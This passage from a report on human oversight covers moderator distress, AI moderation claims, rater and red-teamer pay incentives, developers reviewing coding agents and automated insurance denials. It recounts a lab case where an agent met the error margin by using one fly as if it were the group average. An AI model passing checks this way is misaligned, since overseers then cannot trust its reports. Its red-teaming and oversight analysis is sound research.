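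Sixteen interviews can reveal a mechanism but not how many decisions it makes worse, and the researchers did not check the decisions against a set of correct answers. Chatterjee and Gupta propose, among other changes, that platforms standardise the number of steps for different actions. This seems a sensible place to start, since two extra steps were apparently enough to change what people did with a post.

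### Distress and what the surveys can show

Protecting moderators from disturbing images can conflict with their performance targets. Some platforms offer to blur the images, but the moderators UNI interviewed often turned the blurring off because they could not see the images clearly enough to label them and their performance figures fell. A former TikTok moderator made the same complaint to Abdelkadir and colleagues about a tool that greys out parts of an image.

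*I've Seen Enough* used standard questionnaires to estimate how many moderators have psychiatric disorders. A score of 27.5 or more on the PDS-5 counted as probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 counted as probable depression. In the international sample, 25.9% of moderators had probable PTSD and 48.5% had probable depression. Of the 19 moderators in the Seattle area, five (26.3%) had probable PTSD and eight (42.1%) had probable depression. Among 26 data labellers and technical support workers recruited from the same area, 15.4% had probable PTSD and 30.8% had probable depression.

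In clinical interviews with the Seattle groups, trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in one of the 19 moderators and in nobody from the comparison group, so the questionnaires probably overstate how many moderators have the disorder. The interviewers still rated the moderators' symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's, by one and a half standard deviations. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

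Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 African moderators with the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress. Their average score was 21.9, compared with about 10 in the general population and 10.7 in an earlier survey of 160 moderators from other regions. Fifty-five percent of the African moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe or severe range.

Most respondents (62%) had left the job, so these figures do not describe the African workforce checking content today. Current TikTok moderators averaged 17.2, and former ones 21.1. Perhaps the most distressed people leave, or perhaps distress grows after they leave. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those without work, so unemployment may account for part of the gap. Even so, current TikTok moderators scored well above the earlier sample from other regions.

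Recruitment also affects the results. Abdelkadir and colleagues distributed flyers in moderators' online groups, where people with grievances may be more likely to respond. *I've Seen Enough* recruited through emails to contractors affiliated with a technology company, which may have discouraged people who feared their employer from taking part. Its samples also excluded people too ill to work, since participants had to be working as moderators. Surveys like these can show that serious distress exists and which conditions accompany it, but not what share of all moderators suffer from it.

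A survey taken at one moment also cannot separate cause from effect. The two studies had different findings on exposure. In the international sample of *I've Seen Enough*, the hours a day people spent on distressing material did not predict their symptoms of PTSD or depression. In the African survey, people who saw harmful content more often were more distressed. These results may be compatible, because one study measured hours and the other measured frequency. The Seattle study followed people for three months and found that negative thoughts, stress and avoidant coping predicted later symptoms, but its two groups contained only 45 people.

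Neither study recorded the accuracy of moderation decisions, so they cannot show whether distressed moderators miss more violations, or whether moderators are less accurate in the sixth hour of a shift than in the first. Abdelkadir and colleagues quote moderators who felt detached from themselves at work or treated what they saw as unreal. Detachment might make moderators overlook harm, but it might also allow them to keep looking. Employers already record accuracy scores and time in the system, so they could test whether accuracy changes with hours worked. It is reasonable to suspect that exhaustion and distress lower the detection rate, but the surveys provide no estimate of the effect.

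### Job cuts and Meta's comparison

Many of these jobs have disappeared since 2025. That April, Telus dismissed about 2,000 people who moderated for Meta in Barcelona, according to infoLibre. TikTok cut its moderation teams in the Netherlands (300 people) and Germany (150), and then in London, where infoLibre reports 300 dismissals and Gebrekidan more than 400. In spring 2026, Meta's Irish contractor Covalen announced 720 redundancies. On 1 July 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there, mostly in its moderation and safety department.

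Automation is only part of the explanation, because some of the supervision has moved to cheaper places. After closing the Barcelona centre, Telus expanded its sites in Bulgaria and Guatemala, and Gebrekidan reports that TikTok was moving London work to contractors in Portugal. Still, Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok took down more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and attributes over 97% of the removals to automated detection. That leaves fewer than six million removals for people, who also review videos that stay up.

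Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation companies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta says that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. It reports larger gains in some areas, such as prohibited sexual solicitation, where its systems caught more than twice as much as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

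These are substantial improvements, and tired people with 20 seconds per item may not be hard to outperform. But the 13% figure is difficult to interpret. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that Meta has not explained how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. An overall improvement can also hide worse results in some languages. If English posts accounted for 80% of the human reviewers' mistakes, the AI could make 20% fewer mistakes in English and 15% more in every other language, and the total would still fall by 13%.

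The choice of human reviewers matters just as much. Meta says that before deploying a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires the system to outperform current methods. If the 13% comes from comparing AI with ordinary reviewers working under a quota, it is little evidence of how well those reviewers could do with five minutes per case.

Human judgments are also a shifting standard. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the estimated share of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to reviewers labelling samples differently after better training and changes in the review process.

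Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that the automated systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and often delete legitimate posts. They added that mistakes spread further because the systems work much faster than people. The employees spoke anonymously and gave no error rates, so their account does not refute Meta's average. Both could be true if the remaining mistakes are concentrated in particular languages or communities. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the company to publish its test results. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcome the possible benefits, including less exposure of reviewers to horrific material, but warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language.

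### The cases left for people

Meta intends to concentrate human reviewers on "the most sensitive and difficult areas of enforcement", according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, notes that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing.

Using software to remove the harmless items could either help or hurt detection. Violations then make up more of the queue, which should help moderators stay alert, but each decision becomes harder, and a quota designed for the old mixture becomes too high. Suppose that a shift of 1,500 items used to contain 1,200 easy ones, at 10 seconds each, and 300 hard ones, at 55 seconds each, for a total of just under eight hours. If AI takes over all the easy items and the hard ones still take 55 seconds each, a moderator can finish only about 520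 in eight hours. An employer who kept the quota at 1,500 would be demanding a decision every 19 seconds. None of the published quotas distinguishes between easy and hard items.

Moderation teams are also losing experienced people. According to Știrile ProTV, a Meta employee said that the company was cutting both low-paid contractors and the full-time staff who handled more complex cases, and that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their members. Users who believe that an automated decision was wrong may struggle to reach a person. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, collected 657 complaints from 44 countries in the first half of 2026, 514 of them about Meta's platforms. Infobae notes that the complaints do not prove that the decisions were wrong or that AI made them. Users were known to have appealed in 296 of the cases, but the group could document a reply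 in only 98 of those, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of the replies.

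## Reports from contractors who rate and red-team AI models

Contractors who rate and red-team AI models have more in common with study participants than other supervisors of deployed AI do. They judge AI output on a screen, often at home and for a client whose name they never learn, and some find the work on the same websites where researchers recruit. Their jobs differ from a study mainly in how they are paid and how easily they can lose that income. Most accounts come from journalists, unions and small interview studies, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented.

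### Rating a model's answers

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the American reporter Josh Dzieza, describes the work of Katya, a former journalist who asked for a pseudonym. She applied to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. After an automated webcam interview, she accepted a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions that a chatbot user might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. In her next job, she graded real chatbot conversations on criteria such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions.

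Lists of grading criteria became valuable because developers lack an automatic test for most kinds of work. A computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so developers pay professionals to describe what good work looks like. A mistake in a criterion affects more data than a rater's misjudgment of one answer, because it distorts every grade that depends on that criterion.

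Other rating tasks are much quicker. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews, all from April to July 2025. The report is by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through the contractor Telus, ranks the outputs of two versions of the search algorithm, shown side by side. Another worker on Google projects checks facts all day, with five minutes for each task.

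### Red-teaming a model

Unlike raters, who are given items to judge, red-teamers have to produce an error before anyone can record it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the red-teamer thinks of a harm the model might cause, plays a malicious user in conversation with it, documents any harmful output and how serious it is, and starts again. This testing happens both before release and while the public is using the model.

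Red-teamers include companies' own security staff, outside experts brought in for a project, members of the public who report faults through bounty schemes, and crowd workers. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, including outsourced red-teamers, engineers and product managers. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Interviewees said that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, and that teams rarely designed tests around particular groups of users.

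### Who hires the workers

Developers buy much of this work through intermediaries. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. SOMO found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Some intermediaries, such as Sama in Nairobi, are outsourcing firms with offices and employees. Others, such as Scale AI's platform Outlier, pay independent contractors by the task.

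GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters for Google's products, employs some of them directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that GlobalLogic's full-time "super raters" initially earned $28–32 an hour, while people it later hired through other contractors earned $18–22.

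Job titles can hide what workers do. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) mapped 17 firms with help from a moderators' union. Union members explained that a contract may call someone a customer service representative when the job includes labelling data. That makes it hard to count raters, let alone draw a representative sample of them.

### The overlap with study participants

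The early contractor pools looked much like today's study samples. OpenAI used about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used 324 Americans, mostly from Mechanical Turk and some from Upwork. Most of the 115 who gave demographic details were college graduates.

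The pools of study participants and AI contractors still overlap. Respondents to the American survey named Prolific and Mechanical Turk among the companies they worked for. Surge AI, which supplied the ten participants for the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, also sells training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the people who commission this work may make little distinction between study participants and workers. The researchers held hour-long sessions with 15 people who design moderation, labelling or red-teaming tasks for crowd platforms, 11 people who carry them out and three platform employees. The designers included PhD students and company data analysts. One designer worried that there would be too few "study participants" if workers could filter out sensitive tasks.

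For people who both take part in studies and rate AI models for work, differences in background are a poor explanation for any gap between their results in the two settings. The same person may do a flat-fee study in the morning and a timed rating task in the afternoon. Researchers could give one group of these people identical items under both sets of rules and compare the results.

### The move to specialists

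Developers now also want doctors, lawyers and scientists. The Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, explains that these experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. The table compares their advertised pay with what other workers earn.

| Group | Hourly pay | Origin of the figure |
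|---|---|---|
| American data workers, median | $15 | Survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic raters hired through other contractors | $18–22 | Outlook Business |
| GlobalLogic super raters, full-time | $28–32 | Outlook Business |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's summary of data from job sites |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Mercor's adverts |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Mercor's adverts |

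Arends reports that a data worker at Sama in Nairobi earned about $230 a month before tax for night shifts from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. At 22 shifts a month, that is about $1.30 an hour.

Hourly rates leave out unpaid time. In the American survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker was paid for 29 hours a week. Adding eight unpaid hours of waiting would cut the effective rate from $15 to $11.76 an hour.

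Most specialists probably do this work on the side. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At the average of $111 an hour that Mercor reports, that is just over eight hours a week per person. Fatigue over a long shift is therefore less of a concern for a typical Mercor specialist than for a rater who depends on the job.

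A qualification helps a rater only if the task uses it. One biologist with a doctorate told the American researchers that, apart from one task, people with and without advanced degrees all did the same work. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. It then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. An expert rating answers outside their field is in roughly the same position as a study participant judging unfamiliar material, but the expert has less time to look things up.

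Even a well-matched expert may not stay ahead of the models for long. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models through Surge AI, said he wrote problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, then watched ChatGPT answer them within half an hour. According to Longreads, Dzieza similarly sees each job in the trade as lasting only until machines can imitate it.

### What the pay rules reward

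Participants in most oversight experiments receive a flat fee, sometimes with a small bonus for accuracy. In the American survey, 69% of raters had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker described a video that took ten minutes to check but paid for five. At a rate of $14 an hour, that task pays $1.17, so a rater who spends the full ten minutes earns $7 an hour.

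A hard deadline has a stronger effect. On some Outlier projects, a task that passes its time limit expires and pays nothing. Suppose a one-hour task pays $20. In the first half-hour, another minute of checking costs the rater about $0.33 of time, but in the last minute it puts the whole $20 at risk. The cost of checking, c in the inequality p × d × L > c, therefore jumps near the deadline, when a difficult item most needs attention. The rater then has more reason to submit whatever verdict is ready than to risk missing the deadline for a better one.

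Paying a fixed price per item does not by itself make people careless. The Upwork freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues were paid this way and still took their time, although having to record their screens may have encouraged this. Short time limits and fear of removal are more likely to cause hasty rating than payment per item.

Review by other workers puts a different pressure on specialists, who are safest giving the judgment an ordinary reviewer will recognise as right, even when they know better. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a correct response. Managers advised submitting more good work to raise the average score instead of appealing. Moderators scored by quality analysts face the same pressure.

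Red-teamers can face nearly the opposite incentive. In another account from Outlier, a project gave workers two hours to make a model fail and paid nothing if they didn't succeed. Suppose success pays $40, and a worker has an 80% chance of succeeding within the two hours by attacking a familiar weakness but a 30% chance with an unexplored one. The worker can expect to earn $16 an hour from the familiar weakness and $6 from the unexplored one, so it makes sense to keep attacking known weaknesses. Workers also have a reason to report borderline answers as failures. They earn nothing for a serious attempt that the model withstands, even though that result is useful to the developer.

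That is one person's description of one project, and it is unknown how many other projects pay this way. If many do, studies that pay participants a flat fee could overstate how carefully hurried raters check answers and understate how many faults red-teamers find when their income for the day depends on finding one.

### Losing the work

Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. When Mercor offered her another, the training session began 45 minutes after she signed, at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. She worked until she had to sleep. When work is unreliable, people have an incentive to take every task while it lasts, even when they are too tired to do it well. Study participants who receive a fixed fee for a fixed session don't have this incentive.

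Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for time over the limit, while the number of people on the project tripled. In the American survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. Some platforms suspend workers automatically when they miss a target. A former Outlier worker waited three months for a manager to step in, and concluded that only an automated flag had caused the suspension.

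Larger dismissals have followed disputes or cancelled contracts. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Workers alleged that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests about pay and conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that some were told the reason was a "ramp-down" of the project. Two workers complained to the US National Labor Relations Board. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to WIRED, according to CCStartup's *Google contractor GlobalLogic laid off over 200 AI raters in August* (2025).

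In April 2026, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract. Meta said Sama was the employer. Sama said it was complying with Kenyan law and supporting the people affected, and it offered them counselling. But the worker Arends interviewed said she had used Meta's software throughout, and that Meta's system had tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks. One company can thus control how people check AI while another is responsible for their working conditions.

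### Audits without feedback

Raters are held accountable for individual judgments more often than most study participants are. One Telus worker receives a weekly score based on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that didn't cover the range of answers she saw. But only 14% of the American respondents said their employer's standards were completely clear, and some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. Reviews with unclear standards or unexplained rejections can make people anxious without making them more accurate, because they can't tell what to change.

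They learn even less about the effect of their judgments. Managers on Katya's project referred only to "the client" and never explained what the data was for. A worker who had labelled satellite images still wondered what anyone had used them for. A rater might favour confident, well-written errors for months without finding out that a model had learned to produce them. By contrast, participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues saw the correct answer after every question.

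Pressure to work fast can also remove the independence that makes a human check worthwhile. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater, said that instructions for work on Google's models told raters to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes instead of researching for an hour. If Gemini makes the same mistake as the answer under review, the rater will probably approve the answer. For these shared mistakes, d in the inequality (the chance that checking finds an error) falls close to zero, however conscientious the rater is.

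### Psychological strain among red-teamers

There is little direct evidence on how red-teaming affects people. Some comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed content and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red-teaming, usually alongside other work. Some participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress from acting against one's own values). Interviewees who were good at making a model produce harmful text could feel worse about themselves when they succeeded.

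Across all respondents, average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more weekly exposure to harmful content tended to sleep worse. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, in stretches of about an hour and a half, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours. The survey included only nine red-teamers, too few to establish whether their work is harder on people per hour.

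Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming may distress workers because they help create harmful material instead of only viewing it. Their paper has no sample of its own and relies on comparisons with other work. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a woman they knew was simulated. The experiment makes the argument plausible, but an hour with a virtual victim is weak evidence about months of paid testing. They also note that Anthropic measured its red-teamers' well-being and found that they felt positively about the tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that Anthropic had consulted trust and safety professionals about protecting its red-teamers.

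Mental health support depends heavily on the employer. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional help, though only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. The researchers recruited through technology companies and their suppliers, and 78% of respondents were full-time employees. In the union-backed survey, which included many part-time and contract workers, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

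Study participants can also refuse more easily. Qian and colleagues paid $30 for a session, twice the median hourly wage in the American survey, used placeholders instead of real hateful text, and let people withdraw without penalty. Among the American data workers, 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign a consent form for sensitive content. *Locating Risk* (2025), an interview study of people who design such tasks, found that company policies and platforms rarely help them warn workers about the risks. Some designers who spoke to Qian and colleagues feared that warnings would leave them short of workers.

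None of these studies measured whether strain makes red-teamers miss faults. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees thought that becoming hardened to harmful content could impair judgment. Another wanted diverse teams because members of a targeted group notice things that others overlook, but warned that repeatedly seeing abuse of one's own group has lasting effects. The same person found it easier to test a model with a ready-made list of prompts because someone else had written the offensive words. Such a list spares red-teamers some distress, but they still need to search for harms it leaves out.

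## Interviews and fieldwork with reviewers in companies and agencies

Raters and red-teamers work on whatever a platform sends them. Reviewers in companies and agencies often know more about their cases, and some can decide how closely to check each one. How well they make that decision depends largely on what their employer gives them to work with.

### Seventeen developers and their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the Microsoft researchers Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work. Twelve of them also worked at Microsoft, on separate teams. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and each lasted about an hour. The researchers did not define oversight, so that the developers could explain what it meant to them.

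They describe four forms of oversight, two of which come before the agent does anything. Developers set limits in advance. One engineering manager keeps a list of things the agent may never delete, while others leave the default settings alone. Developers also plan with the agent, agreeing on a design, splitting the work into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines themselves. One developer learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one.

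Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, because most tasks were small and often finished within a minute. Those who noticed trouble relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that a confused agent seldom recovered when corrected, so he stopped it and started again with a better prompt.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code. One developer reads and approves every line of serious software because colleagues make decisions that rely on him knowing exactly how it works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design doesn't matter. The two developers face very different values of L, the checker's own loss from a missed error, in the inequality p × d × L > c.

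Most oversight experiments test only the final check, so they may understate how much protection a careful developer has. For example, a developer who forbids an agent to delete files prevents some errors that would never show up in a detection rate.

### Shortcuts in code review

Agent-written code is slow to review because the developer didn't write it, there is a lot of it, and the agent may change other parts whenever it fixes something. If a change takes 20 minutes to read and needs three corrections, a developer who rereads everything after each correction spends 80 minutes reading.

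The developers found several ways to avoid this. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary or the function names, or asked the agent to diagram the data flow. When the work involved an unfamiliar library or language, the developers tended to trust the agent. One compared two agents' answers and felt more confident if they agreed.

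Passing tests is good evidence that code works, but not proof. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a defect and the tests catch 16 of them. Of the 84 changes that pass, four, or about 5%, are still defective. That may be acceptable for a prototype. But if the agent wrote the code and the tests with the same misunderstanding, the tests will miss nearly every defect that results. In the laboratory study of 36 programmers, most of the defects that passed the automatic check stayed in the code. One interviewee in the Microsoft study argued that people could stop reading the code altogether, but only if they took full responsibility for the tests.

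Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the riskiest of these habits, because that is when the developer is least able to notice a mistake. The developer then resembles a non-specialist study participant, so experiments may apply better to this part of the job than to the rest.

The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and that their shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, since nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. But the researchers didn't count the defects that got through, so we can't tell from the study which shortcuts are good enough.

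### What heavy users can show

The researchers chose heavy users because early adopters tend to meet new problems first. They recruited through professional contacts and then through those people's contacts. Developers at other companies were often reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements, so most of the sample came from one employer. The five participants from elsewhere described similar experiences.

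Like the interviews with Indian moderators, these studies can show that a practice exists and why, but not how common it is. They also rely on what people said about their work rather than records of it. Some people may have made themselves sound more careful than they are, although many were frank about what they skipped.

The researchers expect less experienced users to struggle more. That seems likely for understanding the code, but less certain for the shortcuts, because daily users have seen more successful runs, which can lead them to think checking is unnecessary. The participants also worked mostly at well-funded firms where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered. A developer who sees no point in watching a one-minute task might behave differently with an agent that runs all afternoon.

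### A correct result from the wrong method

An agent sometimes reaches an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method, and a reviewer who looks only at the answer has no reason to object. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe such a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks.

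The agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so the team at first believed the agent had succeeded. When they reconstructed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging across the flies.

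In an invented example, five flies move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres a second, an average of 10. An agent that measures only the middle fly happens to get the right average, but if it picks the fastest fly in the next video, its answer is 60% too high. Relying on one fly also hides how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know before deciding whether the light had any effect.

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight, and the scientists needed all of them here:

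- **Knowledge:** They had to understand how the agent could fail and what an acceptable analysis looked like.
- **Observation:** They needed a record of its steps that they could interpret.
- **Control:** They had to be able to restrict what it did, for example by requiring an average for each fly.
- **Timely intervention:** They had to step in before anyone relied on the result.

According to Passi and Singh, the companies that build agents focus on intervention, through pause buttons and requests for approval, and neglect the knowledge and observation that make intervention useful. Observation can take a lot of time. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two U.S. presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

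An expert can sometimes find a quicker check. In another task, the agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when in the air. The lead researcher, called Ryo in the report, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds but won't catch everything. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

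These scientists were evaluating agents, so looking for faults was their job. The fieldwork shows what experts can find when they have time to retrace an agent's steps, but not how often a biologist facing a paper deadline would retrace them.

### Choosing what to check

A study participant judges isolated items that researchers have chosen. Developers and scientists have to decide for themselves which parts of the work deserve attention. They can ask a colleague and use what they know about the codebase or the experiment, but they also have other work to finish.

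*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reproduced some of this in workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrating on borderline marks, or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. They also wanted a clearer role and contact with other reviewers.

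When people check only some of the items, the overall detection rate is

share of errors among the checked items × detection rate on those items

Suppose a reviewer has time to check a quarter of the items and catches 80% of the errors in them. If the reviewer chooses at random, the checked items contain about 25% of all errors, so the overall detection rate is about 20%. If experience leads the reviewer to the riskiest quarter, which contains 60% of the errors, the rate rises to 48%. If the reviewer chooses the easiest items, the rate could fall below 20%. An experiment that assigns every item measures only the 80% detection rate on checked items, not the effect of choosing which items to check.

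This makes experimental results look too optimistic for workplaces where people check a small part of the output. But a reviewer who knows the codebase may catch more errors per item than a participant seeing the code for the first time. Without data on both effects, it is hard to say which is larger.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had far less time per case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a simple algorithm rather than a learning system. It checks the code for a test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, one of its doctors must sign the denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

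Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. That is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds per claim, whereas spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

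The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars. Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before denying it, as was usual, could cost about as much, so Cigna had previously paid many of these bills. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a doctor who signed a mistaken denial would seldom hear about it.

One patient who did appeal was a physician. Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then examined his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had looked at the individual case and still repeated the mistake, so more time does not guarantee a better decision.

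In its reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)". The system involves no machine learning, but a fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Cigna also said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims it processed this way. The review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and physicians could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna said its doctors did review the mismatched claims and had no incentive to deny them.

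The 94% figure is compatible with the reported 1.2 seconds, because it doesn't show how long doctors spent on the remaining 6%. Neither side has published the share of denials that were wrong. The records suggest that doctors did hardly any checking, but they don't show how many errors a real check would have caught.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. Cigna had argued that it met its health plans' requirement for a doctor's decision because doctors used the algorithm. The judge rejected that argument and dismissed other claims, but did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to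 let them represent a class of 3 million people. As of August 2026, when both sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the trial was set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Child welfare screeners and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers decide which hotline calls need an investigation. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on county records about the family. If the tool scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

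After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong information. For example, the database sometimes returned a zero when a family did have a relevant record, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

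This is close to a seeded-error test, except that the errors were accidental and the workers had no reason to suspect they were being tested. They could compare the score with what the caller had said and look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned to screen calls without the tool. The whole hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), while the busiest Cigna doctor denied about four times that many claims in a month.

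De-Arteaga and colleagues show that the workers didn't follow the tool blindly, but not what share of its serious errors the workers caught. Many of the faulty scores were only slightly off, and even a corrected score is a prediction about a child and may be wrong.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later experiment in another American county that measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five social workers there meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases in the trial, the teams could consult a similar risk score, which they were free to ignore.

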